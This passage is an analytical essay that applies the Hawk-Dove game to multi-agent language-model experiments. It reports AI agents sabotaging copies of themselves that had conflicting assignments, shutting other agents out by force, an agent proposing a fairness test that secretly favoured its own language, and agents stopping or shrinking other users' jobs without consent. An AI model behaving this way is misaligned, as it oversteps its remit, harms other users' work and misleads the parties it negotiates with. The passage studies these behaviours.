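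Other agents do adjust, in a direction that depends on their instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium, where each of two equal bidders bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. When the prompt instead explained the benefit of lower bids and told agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one, they moved towards much lower bids. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. The agents learned from one another's bids, but the prompt had already described the strategy they were to learn.

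The best evidence that identical agents can specialise while they work comes from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 software projects for security flaws. All the agents had the same prompt, but they built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. They could choose where to search, and a flaw counted only if it was new, which rewarded looking where others had not. Agents running the model Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while agents that worked separately in assigned places found 21. But the agents sharing a forum also used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of computation. The experiment does not separate the effect of rewarding new flaws from the effect of talking on the forum.

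### Three copies with incompatible assignments

In the Anthropic experiment closest to a Hawk-Dove contest, three copies of one model worked on the same program. Each was told to convert it into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own.

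Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, and sorted them into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some episodes, however, a Mythos agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

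The contest resembles Hawk-Dove in that the copies were equally capable, only one language could win, and fighting used up time without producing a working program. Passivity resembles the asymmetric equilibrium, in which one player is a Hawk and the others are Doves. An episode that never settled is more like a war of attrition in which no player reaches the limit of how long it will hold out.

The differences matter more for the biological prediction. The copies had different assignments, so they did not start with identical inputs, and one language might have been better suited to the job. They could also write to each other, explain their orders and ask a human to decide, none of which the basic game allows. Most importantly, nothing carried over from one episode to the next, so giving up or winning by force did not change how common either strategy was in later episodes. The shift from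 force to truce came with new models that Anthropic had trained, so we cannot treat it as a population moving towards an equilibrium.

Every episode also used three copies of the same model, so the experiment could not show how a model that seeks a truce would fare against one that does not. If the aggressive model won, a population of truce-makers would be as easy to invade as a population of Doves. If the truce-makers fought back until the other side stopped, they would be more like Retaliators. Mixing the models within an episode would help tell these cases apart.

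In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed that the fastest of their versions would win, and the losers then gave up their assignments. Such a test can end a conflict much as a coin toss does, but it was not neutral. One agent looked for measures that seemed fair but would probably favour its own language.

### Visible roles and leaders

In shared code, a convention could be based on who wrote each file, because the system records authorship. Anthropic saw something like respect for ownership when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often changed the same files, and much of their work conflicted and never made it into the final program. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files.

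This is weaker evidence for a Bourgeois strategy than it appears, because Anthropic measured how much of each file other agents had written, not what happened when an agent wanted to change someone else's file. Agents may have stayed apart because they had enough to do in their own files, just as butterflies may have avoided long fights because other patches were available. Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its work accepted, so avoiding other agents' files was not the only way to prevent conflict.

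Assigning roles made little difference in the same project. Some groups received a list of teams to form, and others had one agent named as chief executive, but the resulting games were poor in every case. As in the experiments with copies named Leader and Follower, giving an agent a title does not necessarily determine which agent should do what.

Leaders made more difference in some of the tests in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), where each agent served a different user. The users' requests competed for a computing budget, places in a queue for software changes, clinic appointments, or a group order or booking. In every setting, teams whose members could exchange messages did worse overall than a single agent that served everyone. With the computing budget, for example, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with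 64 per cent for the single agent.

Some agents did too little, and others were too forceful. As teams sharing the budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did.

Neither failure fits Hawk-Dove neatly. A Dove gives up the prize to avoid injury, but an inactive agent left its own user's work undone without avoiding any comparable harm. Fights in Hawk-Dove reduce the group's total payoff, but episodes in which agents interfered with others' jobs usually had better group results, perhaps because some of the jobs they stopped were less valuable.

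For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own. Leaders with sole control over the jobs and leaders that could only give advice both improved results at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent for everyone, though teams of 16 did not. A leader that only gives advice works somewhat like Aumann's traffic light, because it tells each agent when to go ahead and when to hold back. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium only if no agent could gain by ignoring the advice, which the experiment does not establish.

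In the software queue, a leader helped when the whole team also knew the order of priority and the leader announced which change to drop. Teams then reached 97 per cent of the best result, up from about 80 per cent. But Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader when they knew the order, because that was enough to settle who should go first.

Letting only a leader place group orders did not help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders this way, Opus 5 teams honoured the user's request 47 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in unchanged reruns. The main problem seems to have been timing. Agents can follow a signal about who should yield only if it arrives before they act, and they often placed the order before a message with the request had reached them. Making them read all waiting messages first raised success to 73 per cent.

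### How far the evolutionary model reaches

Pilgrim and colleagues describe a debate in which Hendrycks and others warn that AI systems will evolve under competition, while Boudry and Friederich, among others, question how serious or how near the threat is. Two separate objections to applying Hawk-Dove to AI agents are easy to confuse. One is that language models adapt too little, and the other is that copies of a model are too similar.

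The weaker objection is that the agents do not adapt. Hawks and Doves that keep one strategy for life do not adapt either, and selection still acts on them. The agents in the simulated market learned nothing, yet the population changed in 25 rounds. The models in the pool game barely changed their contributions, and simulated copying still favoured some models over others. Fixed behaviour rules out learning within a task as the mechanism, but selection could still act among models and prompts.

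The similarity between copies is a more serious obstacle. If one model supplies most of the agents and they all receive similar prompts, there may be only one type to select from. A developer could also replace that model before users' choices had much effect. Mixtures of types are more plausible where many users choose among several models, change their prompts and can see which set-ups do well.

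Selection could also favour a single model whose copies divide between actions. *Alignment by Socialization* considers a case where one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A single copy does best by always choosing that action, but a lineage of copies can divide between two. Dividing may protect the lineage, because if all copies faced the same conditions and chose the usual action, its failure could eliminate them all at once. Such a division would not need a rare-type advantage, so different behaviour among copies would not by itself show that they were playing Hawk-Dove.

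None of these studies combines all the parts of the biological result in a contest over one prize. The simulated market had selection but gave rare types no advantage, while the traffic experiment, which did give them one, lacked selection. Willis and colleagues' disaster game had both, but its agents contributed to a common good rather than fighting over a prize. A closer test would put different models into Anthropic's three-agent conflict, measure what each gained and lost, and copy the successful set-ups into the next round. If aggressive set-ups spread when they were rare and declined when they were common, the agents would be following the biological model.
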